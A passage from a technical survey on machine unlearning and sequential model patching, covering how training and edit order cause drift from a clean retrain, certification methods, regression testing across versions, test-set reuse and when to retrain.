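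Results for language models are more encouraging. Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, continued the pretraining of models with up to 10 billion weights on new text. They raised the learning rate again at the start, then lowered it gradually, and replayed a small share of the old text. The models matched ones trained from scratch on all the text in final loss and average test scores. One possible reason for the difference is that pretraining passes over most text only about once, while Ash and Adams trained their classifiers on the first half of the data until the classifiers fit it almost perfectly. A corrective fine-tune often makes several passes over a small dataset, which is closer to what Ash and Adams did.

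## How the order of training and patching changes the result

Ash and Adams's classifiers differed from freshly trained ones even though both had seen the same data. Similarly, two models that went through the same training stages in different orders can respond differently to the same patch, and applying the same patches in a different order can produce a different model. This path dependence is a source of drift because the clean retrain is the same whatever order the deletion requests arrive in, so patched models that differ by order cannot all match it.

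### One unlearning pass after two training orders

Yu, He and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, ask whether a single unlearning procedure can turn both models into the clean retrain. They measure the distance between a patched model θᵤ and a retrained model θᵣ by their predictions on m test inputs:

d(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/m)·Σ ‖prediction of θᵤ on xᵢ − prediction of θᵣ on xᵢ‖²

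The two models count as equivalent if d is at most a chosen tolerance ε. The result concerns local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local unless they also train on the retain set.

The proof uses a linear model with more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Each training stage fits its own dataset while staying close to the previous weights, by minimising

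‖Xθ − y‖² + μ·‖θ − θ_prev‖²

Training on dataset A and then B gives the weights θ_AB, and the reverse order gives θ_BA. Coincidences aside, the two are equal only if every input in A is orthogonal to every input in B. Both models then go through gradient ascent on k examples from the forget set, with step size η:

new θ = θ + (2η/k)·X_Uᵀ(X_Uθ − y_U)

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the targets y_U. If Δ₀ is the difference in weights before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

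Δₜ = (I + M_U)ᵗ·Δ₀, with M_U = (2η/k)·X_UᵀX_U

M_U has no negative eigenvalues, so the difference can't shrink in any direction. The difference stays the same in directions the forget set doesn't use. In a direction with a positive eigenvalue λ, it grows by a factor of 1 + λ per step, so the two models' predictions diverge exponentially. In the drift recursion, a pass of t steps has ρ = (1 + λ)ᵗ in that direction.

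For example, suppose a model has two weights that both start at 0, and μ is 1. Dataset A has a single example with input (1, 0) and target 1, which pulls the first weight towards 1. Dataset B has a single example with input (1, 1) and target 0, which pulls the sum of the weights towards 0. Training on A and then B gives (0.33, −0.17), while training on B and then A gives (0.50, 0). If the developer then has to delete A, the clean retrain uses only B and gives (0, 0). With η = 0.05, each step of gradient ascent on A multiplies the first weight's distance from 1 by 1.1 and does not change the second weight.

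| Steps | First weight, A then B | First weight, B then A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 7 | −0.30 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 20 | −3.5 | −2.4 | 1.1 |
| 50 | −77 | −58 | 20 |

The best stopping point is about 4 steps for the first model and about 7 for the second. A developer who doesn't know the training order can't tell which applies. Even at its best stopping point, the first model has a second weight of −0.17, compared with 0 in the clean retrain.

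The exponential growth matters less than it sounds, because the difference between the two models at most doubles by the time gradient ascent should stop on either one. The difference becomes large only after both models have passed the clean retrain, and by then gradient ascent has ruined both.

### Four orderings of the same fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues then tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one in four stages: following instructions, facts about TOFU's invented authors, school arithmetic, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and the other three stages kept their order, so all four versions of a model have the same clean retrain. Each version then unlearned the refusals in one pass over the data. (The refusals served as a realistic training stage to delete. The aim was not to make models less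 safe.)

The forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of the trained refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. The table gives the scores for gradient ascent, with the lowest and highest changes in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last | Change in arithmetic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 | −7.9 to +38.7 |
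| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 | −14.3 to −2.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 | +12.1 to +36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 | −55.4 to +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 | −22.5 to +5.9 |

In the smallest Llama model, refusals became about 2,700 times less likely if the model had learned them first, but only 1.2 times less likely if it had learned them last. The effect on arithmetic varied by more than 20 points between orderings in four of the five models. This effect wasn't always harmful, since Llama 2 13B improved at arithmetic in every ordering.

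Yu and colleagues call the slow forgetting of the latest material the recency effect. They also tested NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO without a reference model. The version that had learned the refusals last forgot them most slowly in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Both exceptions were Qwen models with SimNPO, although the paper's text mentions only one.

The size of gradient-ascent steps may explain part of the effect. A model that has just learned an answer likely gives it a probability close to 1, where gradient ascent takes its smallest steps. But step size can't be the whole explanation, because some versions of the two smaller Llama models had nearly identical predictions before unlearning and still diverged.

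Versions that forgot less were often damaged less, but the Qwen 1.5B version that had learned the refusals last forgot the least under gradient ascent and still lost 55 points in arithmetic. All versions had the same amount of unlearning. In practice, a developer might instead stop each model at the same level of forgetting, and the experiment doesn't show how much the models would then differ. Most results come from single runs. In further tests with different learning rates, the recency effect appeared at every rate in Qwen 1.5B, but only at the higher rates in Llama.

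Training order can also affect how much a model forgets. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion weights learned a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers for each of 40 unsafe prompts. It learned them in one of six orders and then unlearned one of the harmful wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the wording targeted for unlearning became less likely.

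### What the theorem rules out

Yu and colleagues conclude that when a model is trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only the forget set, it works without knowledge of the training history, and it matches the clean retrain. They prove this only for gradient ascent on a linear model. For NPO, SimNPO and real networks, the evidence is experimental.

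The theorem doesn't cover methods that use the retain set. In the two-weight example, the developer could minimise the clean retrain's loss, (θ₁ + θ₂)² + θ₁² + θ₂². With the same step size of 0.05, each step of ordinary gradient descent shrinks the difference between the two models by 30%, and both approach (0, 0). Shang and colleagues' constant error bound similarly relies on Newton steps that use the gradient over all retained data. For large networks, whose loss isn't convex, retain data helps but doesn't guarantee the same result. The theorem also doesn't exclude adjusting the number of steps to the training history, if the developer knows it.

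The theorem also doesn't show that every patched model is far from the clean retrain. If two patched models are both within ε of the retrain, the distance d between them is at most 4ε. A larger distance proves that at least one of them is more than ε from the retrain, but the other may still be within ε. Yu and colleagues didn't compare their language models with retrained ones, so the experiments don't show how far any particular model had drifted.

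### The order of the patches

For very small patches, the effect of order can be calculated. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two corrections at the current weights, and H_A and H_B their matrices of second derivatives. One step on A and then one on B leads to different weights from the reverse order, and the difference is approximately

η²·(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B)

Halving the step size cuts this difference to a quarter. It disappears if neither correction changes the other's gradient, so order should matter most for corrections that overlap. *Commutator Memory* (2026) measures how this difference shrinks in language models as training continues.

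Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested larger patches. Kwon and colleagues had suggested that edits made with their method lead to the same state in any order. Schessl used their software to remove pairs of facts, in both orders, from three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion weights. For two overlapping facts, that the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are in Paris, the distance between the final weights from the two orders was 81 to 100% of the size of the combined edit. For the location of the Eiffel Tower and the inventor of Python, it was 47 to 68%.

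The order also affected a fact that neither edit targeted. In one model, the average probability per word piece of the correct answer about the Colosseum was about 43% after one order and 0.15% after the other. Erased facts also partly returned. In the smallest model, erasing the fact about the Eiffel Tower lowered the probability of the correct answer from 95% to 0.01%, and two further removals raised it to only 0.8%. Schessl tested only six facts and one edit strength, without repeated runs, and didn't retrain any model for comparison.

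Results from longer series of edits are mixed:

- *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) compared series in which the last edit had the same subject as the first with series in which it had a different one. The first edit survived much less well when the subject was the same, which supports the explanation by overlap.
- *EAMET* (2025) applied 10,000 edits in the original order and in three random ones. Results hardly changed, except for a drop of about 2% on ZsRE, where facts about the same subject had been next to each other before the shuffling. The paper's editor protects earlier edits.
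- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, sorted 4,000 edits by difficulty. After 1,500 AlphaEdit edits, the model that had started with the hardest scored 54.7, compared with 82.8 for the one that had started with the easiest.

The 28-point gap in the last experiment isn't purely an effect of order, because after 1,500 of the 4,000 edits the two models had received different facts. They had received the same facts only by the end, when all orders scored between 50 and 53 because every model had collapsed. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues rescaled each new value to a length measured on the original model, the final scores were between 82 and 84. In this test, order mainly determined how early the models collapsed. The batch-equivalent edits that match the joint patch don't depend on order, apart from rounding.

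Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) deleted the same 48 memorised images from the image generator Stable Diffusion in three orders (*Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization*). A deletion counted as successful if the final model produced no copies of the image and still made pictures of acceptable quality. Fine-tuning on retained images alone succeeded for 26% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points between runs. Their method succeeded for 99%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. It records how each deletion changed the model's output and penalises later updates only if they reverse that change. The records include noisy copies of the deleted images, so the objection to hidden states applies here too.

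Order also matters in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training examples, so an earlier stage changes the data that a later stage uses. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports on two models with equal accuracy, one trained on fixed examples and the other on a teacher's feedback on its own answers. The two responded very differently to later reinforcement learning, which an accuracy test before that stage would not have predicted.

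Keeping patches separate largely removes the effect of order. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model in two stages, each changing a separate set of added weights, and the results of three orderings were within 0.2 points of one another. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trains a patch for each deletion request from the original weights, then combines the patches. With 50 requests, the scores were identical in the original, reversed and random orders.

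### Order-invariance as a requirement

*ICCU* requires that the result of sequential unlearning not depend on the order of requests, and meets this requirement without changing any weights. A language model summarises each forget set as a few written rules about what to refuse, and the developer adds them to a common list. The list is the same whatever order the requests arrive in, and the developer can withdraw a request just by deleting its rules. In tests with two models, the rules blocked at least 93% of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They also blocked about 3% of general-knowledge questions.

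Order-invariance is a sensible but weak requirement for deletions. If two orders of the same requests produce models a distance D apart, at least one of them is D/2 or more from the clean retrain. But even if every order produces the same model, that model can still differ from the clean retrain. For example, ICCU's underlying model still contains everything it was supposed to forget, and ICCU refuses questions that a clean retrain would try to answer.

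For other patches, order sometimes has to matter, such as when a later edit replaces an earlier one. An order-invariant method would then need the date of each edit, or some other sign of which correction is current.

### A separate reference for each deletion

So far, the target has been a clean retrain with all deletions applied. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) argue that this target is needlessly strict when the requests come from unrelated people. The hundredth person to ask for deletion wants to know whether their own data still influence the model. Comparing the model with the clean retrain also counts the other 99 deletions, so the developer needs more noise or more computation as requests accumulate.

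Their alternative is a counterfactual reference model. For the third deletion request, this is the model the developer would have obtained if the third person's data had never been in the training set and the first two deletions had gone ahead as they did. The released model must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from this reference. Each person's guarantee also survives later deletions, because both models go through the same updates from then on.

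The paper's method, CoSU, takes K noisy gradient steps on the retained data after each request. It requires a strongly convex loss whose curvature always lies between m and L. Each step then shrinks the distance between any two models by a factor of at least c = 1 − m/L, not counting the noise. Just before release, the actual model and the counterfactual one are at most

g·(M/m)·cᴷ

apart, again leaving out the noise. Here g is the number of records in the request, and M is the largest possible gradient of one record's loss. The number of earlier requests doesn't appear in this bound, so the noise needed to hide the gap stays bounded too. Part of the noise from earlier releases is still in the model, and CoSU adds only what is missing.

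Benarroch and colleagues tested CoSU on handwritten digits from 2,480 people. The model was a logistic regression on features from a fixed network. They deleted all the images from 100 people, one person at a time, with ε = 0.5.

| Method | Steps per request | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy at the worst request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 200 | 88.3 (after the last request) | – |
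| CoSU | 51 | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| CoSU | 15 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| CoSU | 5 | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| Differential privacy in training, no updates | 0 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

In this model L/m is about 51, so 91% of an inherited difference remains after five steps and 36% remains after 51 steps. These fractions are the values of ρ in the drift recursion.

In a separate test with 50 requests to delete one record each, CoSU reached about 88.5% accuracy with five steps per request. Descent-to-Delete, which has to match the clean retrain, needed about 340 steps per request for similar accuracy. CoSU needed fewer steps at least partly because it has an easier target, since the two methods certify different things at the same ε.

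The guarantee fails if one request leads to another, for example when a company's employees leave a service together. Benarroch and colleagues demonstrated this with 16 copies of one mislabelled image. An attacker who saw the final model's weights tried to tell whether the copies had been in the training data. The measured leakage was 0.15, within the certified limit of 0.30, when a single request deleted all the copies, but it rose to 0.91 when the developer split the deletion into eight separately certified requests. Leakage for an ordinary person's images stayed below the limit in every case.

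The remedy is to certify related requests jointly, which requires more noise. If all requests are related and of equal size, the standard deviation of the noise in the model eventually has to be 1/(1 − cᴷ) times as large. With the values from the digit experiment, this factor is about 11 for five steps per request and 1.6 for 51.

The counterfactual reference works for protecting individuals, but it doesn't measure drift. The reference model went through the same earlier patches in the same order, so damage from those patches affects both models and doesn't count against the released one. A model trained with enough differential privacy even passes this comparison for every request without any update. For CoSU, Benarroch and colleagues therefore also bound how much the model's loss on the retained data exceeds the lowest possible loss. If the number of steps per request is fixed and request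 size is limited, this bound levels off as requests accumulate.

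## Measuring drift without a retrained copy

Developers patch a model to avoid a clean retrain, so they seldom have a retrained copy to compare it with. Four substitutes give partial evidence of drift: distance from the original model, a fixed set of behavioural tests, small models that the developer both patches and retrains, and probes for suppressed knowledge.

### Distance from the original model

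The simplest measure of drift is how far the weights have moved from their original values, which requires only a saved copy of the original weights. *Unrolling SGD* (2021), an early study of unlearning in image classifiers, derives an error that depends on this distance and the number of training steps. The error grew with the number of steps in all four test settings. A penalty meant to shorten the distance didn't reduce it consistently.

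Changes in a model's output are a better guide to what it has forgotten. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned many copies of a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then measured the loss on six unrelated tests. They compared this loss with the KL divergence on prompts from the new task,

KL = Σ p₀·log(p₀/p)

where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to each possible answer. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a small image classifier. The size of the weight change did not match forgetting consistently. For the small classifier, they also worked out which correct labels would change the output least, and training on those labels caused the least forgetting of all.

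*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting in its own experiments. The correlation was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

Both results come from single fine-tunes. Over a series of patches, the developer has to measure from the original model, because the divergences between neighbouring versions don't add up to the total. Suppose one patch lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.8 and the next lowers it to 0.7. The divergence is 0.037 for the first step and 0.026 for the second, but 0.116 from the original model to the final one. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the change, so ten equal steps in one direction produce about 100 times the divergence of a single step.

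Distance from the original also can't separate damage from repair, since a clean retrain would differ from the original too.

### Fixed behavioural tests

A fixed set of questions shows directly whether earlier corrections and general abilities survive later patches. The developer needs the questions, a way to grade the answers and the original model's answers. An average score is not enough, because a patch that breaks 30 answers in 1,000 and fixes 30 others leaves it unchanged. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong.

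*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) tests for lost accuracy using the fact that two versions are equally accurate wherever they give the same answer. If they disagree on 0.4% of real inputs, accuracy can have fallen by at most 0.4 points, and the developer doesn't need any correct answers to establish this. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the tests on harmless updates finished without correct answers. Otherwise, the method grades a sample of the disagreements.

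Disagreement between two versions of a model sets an upper limit on the accuracy lost but doesn't measure it. When Balachandran retrained classifiers with 10% of the labels wrong, the median disagreement was 0.5% and the median loss of accuracy was 0.05 points. Crudely compressing the weights produced 15% disagreement and a 14-point loss. The method suits tasks with definite answers, and Balachandran excludes open-ended text graded by another model.

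A test may find no significant harm only because it is too small. Suppose a patch lowers a score by 20 points, the developer tolerates a loss of 5, and the test has a standard error of 10. A lenient rule that approves the patch unless the loss is statistically significantly greater than 5 points would approve it 56% of the time. A strict rule that requires statistically significant evidence that the loss is below 5 points would approve it 0.08% of the time. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) give this example in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. They also simulate an update whose loss slightly exceeds the tolerance on one of 32 groups of questions. With 512 questions per group, the lenient rule approved the update in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%.

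The strict rule needs a lot of data. In the same paper's experiments on digit images, the rule kept the old model every time, even when the new model had better average accuracy.

The grader can change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of language models that score essays. Severity shifted in all five comparisons, and a measure of agreement clearly shifted in four. A developer who uses such a grader should therefore keep its version fixed, or save the original model's answers and regrade them with the new version of the grader.

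### Approval against the last version

Suppose a developer compares each patched model only with its predecessor and accepts a loss of up to 0.5 points. Twenty patches can then lose 10 points in total, even though each one stays within the limit.

The loss from each patch is also hard to detect. If a patch changes whether the answer is right on 6% of 1,000 questions, the difference in score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the loss itself. After twenty patches, the current and original models might differ in this way on 20% of the questions. The standard error is then 1.4 points, so the developer can easily detect a loss of 10 points by comparing the two models on the same questions.

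Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A series of drugs that are each "not much worse" than the last can end up much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update diagnostic software under a protocol agreed in advance. They judged software by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

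In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before it, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposed updates improved at first, then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows the sensitivity of the final approved model.

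| Policy | Steady decline (%) | Rises and falls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Limit on bad approvals | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| Limit relative to proven improvements | 77.7 | 79.9 |

Comparing each new version with the previous one failed when the model declined steadily. Comparing it with the first version prevented this failure, but allowed a model that had improved to slide back towards its starting level.

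The last two policies require a candidate to be acceptable relative to every model approved so far. They test it against the oldest model first and stop at the first failure. A bad approval is a candidate that passes the tests but does not actually meet this standard. The first of the two policies keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time points at or below 0.2. Each candidate uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the candidate leaves the window. The other policy also gains allowance whenever a model proves better than the previous benchmark.

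Neither policy can guarantee this indefinitely without giving up many useful updates, because with an unlimited window, used allowance would never be restored. More cautious approval also delays improvements. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current model, average sensitivity over the simulation was 75.3% with the limit on bad approvals and 77.1% with comparison to the last version, though both ended at about 80%.

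The guarantees also assume stable conditions. When the ranking of the models changed over time, the policy that limits bad approvals ended with a score of 63%, while the first model would have scored 77%. This weakness matters for chat models because people's questions change. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses it.

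Balachandran limits the probability of any false verdict across an unlimited series of updates. Each audit uses fresh data and a share of one error budget, and that share is inversely proportional to the square of the audit's number. With a total budget of 5%, the first audit could have an error probability of 3% and the tenth 0.03%, and with 95% probability no verdict in the whole series is false. This rules out only the part of bio-creep that comes from false verdicts, although Balachandran claims that it rules out bio-creep. A correct verdict means that the loss against the last version is below the tolerance, so twenty correct verdicts with a tolerance of 0.5 points still allow a total loss of almost 10 points.

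### Repeated use of one test set

Test questions become less reliable when their results influence what the developer tries next. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a prediction model on the same 100 test cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. Separate tests of each change, each with a 10% error rate, approved at least one change in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated an improvement of at least 0.02 in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. But the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

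Under their remedy, the developer learns only whether a change passed, and one 10% error allowance is divided among all possible sequences of passes and failures. When a change passes, its share of the allowance goes to later tests. This kept the error rate within 10%. In another simulation, with 15 mostly useful changes, a standard correction approved two on average, and the best of the new procedures approved 5.5.

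The danger of reusing a test depends on how much it reveals each time. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied how many questions a test needs to keep the best score accurate over k submissions. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of questions grows in proportion to log k. If users can weight the criteria as they like, and the number of criteria grows with log k, the number of questions grows with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the number of questions needed in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second.

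They also tried to overfit four public language-model benchmarks on purpose. With feedback on separate tasks, 95% of trials produced a false winner, which ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. With only a single overall score, 49% did. These attacks used thousands of submissions, far more than the number of patches in a typical series. Earlier studies of ordinary use, including one of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, found little severe overfitting. Still, a patched model needs tests of many separate behaviours, which puts it in the riskier case of separate feedback.

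Choosing among candidates also makes the winner's score too high. If ten equally good models have a true accuracy of 80% and the standard error is 2 points, the best will score about 83% by luck, assuming independent errors. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses this by repeatedly splitting the questions into a part for choosing and a part for reporting. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates on one dataset. The search approved a candidate in 97.5% of trials without a correction and in 3.0% with a correction.

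*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that developers can reuse the questions that selected the current model without raising the rate of false approvals. Luck inflated the current model's score on these questions, which makes an update look worse by comparison. Reuse also saves money because the developer already has the current model's answers, so a budget of 256 new answers covers 256 comparisons instead of 128. The proof requires the developer to choose the recipe for the update before seeing the results, so it doesn't cover a patch written to correct the current model's failures on those questions.

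New questions help, but they change what the score measures. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) therefore restarts its calculation whenever a benchmark gains questions, and gives each version its own share of the error budget. To track drift across such a change, a developer would also have to run the original model on the new questions.

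### Small models with a clean retrain

A developer can measure drift directly on a small model, because retraining it takes much less compute. A model with a hundredth of the weights, trained on a hundredth of the text, needs about a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic. The developer can apply the planned series of patches to the small model, retrain it at several points with different seeds, and check which of the measures that don't require retraining tracks the true drift.

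Retrained models can also show what to test for. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) studied image classifiers that had to forget a whole class. Existing methods lowered the probability of the forgotten class and passed the usual tests. But a retrained model also divides its probability among the remaining classes in a characteristic way. A model trained without trucks, for example, would probably classify many trucks as cars. A new test based on the most similar class found traces that the usual tests had missed. Training the model to imitate the retrained model's pattern reduced the gap on this test by 46% compared with the best earlier method.

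Results from a small model may not hold for a large one. In the safety fine-tuning experiments by Zhao and colleagues, for example, only the larger models forgot selectively. Results that change steadily across several model sizes are better evidence than results at one size, but a large model may still not follow the trend.

### Probes for suppressed knowledge

A low score on deleted material can mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer expresses it. One way to tell is relearning, in which the developer briefly trains a copy of the model on some of the deleted examples and tests it on the others. If its score on the others rises quickly, the weights probably still contained that knowledge.

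However, a clean retrain would also learn some of this material quickly, because related data remain in its training set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, point out that measures such as relearning time mean little without a retrained model for comparison, and the people who ask for deletion don't have one. The probe also requires the developer to keep some of the data it was supposed to delete. Invented facts avoid both problems, since a developer can train a small test model on them and then retrain it without them.

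Compressing a patched model is another way to probe it. Developers routinely store weights with fewer digits or remove the smallest ones to make a model cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that this can restore forgotten knowledge, and later tests on a different model family had the same result. Before compression, the unlearned models gave the deleted answers less probability than a retrained model did. Strong compression raised that probability well above the retrained model's, with little loss of general ability. This is probably because unlearning often adds small changes on top of knowledge that stays in the weights, and rounding can cancel them. Developers should therefore test a patched model in the form they will release.

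Both probes can detect remaining knowledge, but a negative result doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a stronger probe might still find it. Neither probe measures damage to other abilities. The developer also has to repeat both probes for earlier deletions after each new patch, since later patches can bring deleted knowledge back.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can pass the common kinds of verification and still retain information from the deleted data. For outsiders, a passed check is therefore weaker evidence when the provider has a reason to cheat.

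### Prediction errors as a warning

In a Kalman filter, a run of prediction errors with the same sign can reveal a fault before any single error looks unusual. Developers could apply the same idea to patches. This is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tested it as a warning system for patched networks. It could work as follows:

1. Keep the original model and a set of questions that no patch uses.
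2. Before patching the current model, apply the patch to a copy of the original and record the change in score. This is the prediction.
3. Patch the current model and record the actual change.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual change, and keep a running total of these errors.

If earlier patches don't affect what later ones do, the errors should scatter around zero. Suppose they are −0.2, −0.1, −0.4, −0.3, −0.5, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9 points. With a standard error of about 1 point, each could easily be noise. But eight independent errors would all have the same sign less than 1% of the time, and these also tend to grow and add up to −3.8 points. Wuerkaixi and colleagues found cascading degradation in unlearning using a very similar comparison.

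The test detects patches that do more harm to the current model than to the original, but it misses a constant loss. A patch that lowers both models' scores by 0.5 points has a prediction error of zero, yet twenty such patches lower the score by 10 points, so the developer also has to compare the current model's total score with the original's. The prediction is unsuitable for a patch that depends on an earlier one, such as a second change to the same fact. A filter calculates how large its errors should be, but the developer would have to estimate the expected error size by repeating some patches with different seeds.

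Predicting individual answers would be more useful but seems harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no signal that predicts across tasks which answers an update will break. An average over many questions may be easier to predict, because unrelated errors partly cancel. Like any other test set, the questions also become less reliable if the developer redesigns patches until the warning disappears.

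## When to retrain

Tests and bounds can show how far a model has drifted, but not whether retraining is worthwhile. A developer can retrain after a fixed number of patches, when the total error from all patches reaches an agreed limit, or when a measurement reaches an alarm level. The best rule depends on how drift grows.

### The best fixed interval

Suppose a retrain costs C and removes all drift. Each patch then adds a to the harm that the model does before the next patch arrives, so the harm is a after one patch, 2a after two and Na after N. Both C and a have to be in the same unit, such as money. Over N patches, the harm adds up to a·N(N + 1)/2, or about aN²/2. Adding the retrain and dividing by N gives the average cost per patch:

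C/N + aN/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its slope, −C/N² + a/2, is zero, so the best interval is

N = √(2C/a)

With C = 5,000 and a = 1, the formula gives a retraining interval of 100 patches. Retraining and harm then each average 50 per patch. Inventory managers use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time.

Rough estimates of C and a are good enough. If a developer overestimates C by a factor of four, the interval doubles and the average cost rises from 100 to 125. Retraining twice as often as is optimal also raises it to 125.

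The results so far assume that harm grows by the same amount with every patch. The next table gives the best retraining interval when harm grows in other ways. Its values come from the drift recursion, with each patch adding one unit of new error and each unit of drift counting as one unit of harm.

| How drift grows | Drift after 100 patches | Best interval, C = 5,000 | Best interval, C = 20,000 |
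|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off (ρ = 0.9) | 10 | Never retrain | Never retrain |
| Errors in unrelated directions (ρ = 1) | 10 | About 610 | About 1,530 |
| Errors in the same direction (ρ = 1) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Exponentially (ρ = 1.05) | 2,610 | 45 | 64 |

When drift levels off, a retrain reduces it only temporarily. At ρ = 0.9, drift settles at 10. Over the first three patches after a retrain it is 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so the retrain saves 9, 8.1 and 7.29 units of harm. The savings over all later patches add up to 90, so retraining is never worthwhile if it costs more than the equivalent of 90 units of harm. In general, the total saving is δρ/(1 − ρ)², which at ρ = 0.5 is only 2δ, or twice the new error from a single patch. The Newton updates of Shang and colleagues also belong in this row, since they keep every accepted model within a fixed distance of its clean retrain. If drift levels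 off at an unacceptable level, the developer needs a better patching method, because at ρ = 0.9 drift returns to 90% of that level within 22 patches of a retrain.

The first two rows have the same drift after 100 patches but require different decisions. The developer therefore can't decide when to retrain from a single measurement of drift and also needs to know the trend.

With exponential growth, the retraining interval depends mainly on when the growth becomes rapid. Quadrupling the cost of a retrain extends the interval only from 45 to 64 patches. Choosing the wrong interval is also more expensive. A developer who expected linear growth and retrained every 100 patches would incur a cost of about 580 per patch instead of 166. Some editing methods fail even more abruptly. With history-regularised MEMIT, for example, the weights grew sharply around edit 6,000. A developer using such a method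 should retrain well before that point, almost regardless of the cost.

### Error budgets and alarms

An error budget, such as the certified one for linear models, triggers a retrain based on the running total of patch errors rather than the number of patches. This rule is safe if inherited errors at most add up. It triggers retrains too early if errors partly cancel, and too late if each patch amplifies inherited error (ρ > 1). At ρ = 1.05, a hundred patches that each add one unit of new error bring the running total to 100, while the actual drift is 2,610.

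An alarm can work without a forecast of the whole curve, as long as the harm shows up in something the developer measures, early enough to act. Early warning matters because patching usually continues during a retrain. Suppose drift has to stay below 100 and the developer applies 20 patches during a retrain. If drift grows linearly by one unit per patch, the alarm level can be 80. At ρ = 1.05, it has to be about 25, because drift will roughly quadruple before the new model is ready.

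### Fixed intervals and alarms in experiments

Research on cost-aware retraining compares these rules for a related problem, in which an unpatched model becomes outdated as the world changes. In that problem too, the harm grows until the next retrain, so the results on timing are relevant, but the savings may not be the same size for patched models.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) introduces CARA, a method that uses past data to estimate the cost of keeping an outdated model. One version retrains when the estimated cost in the current period passes a threshold, and another retrains when the accumulated cost does. A third retrains at the fixed interval that would have had the lowest cost on earlier data.

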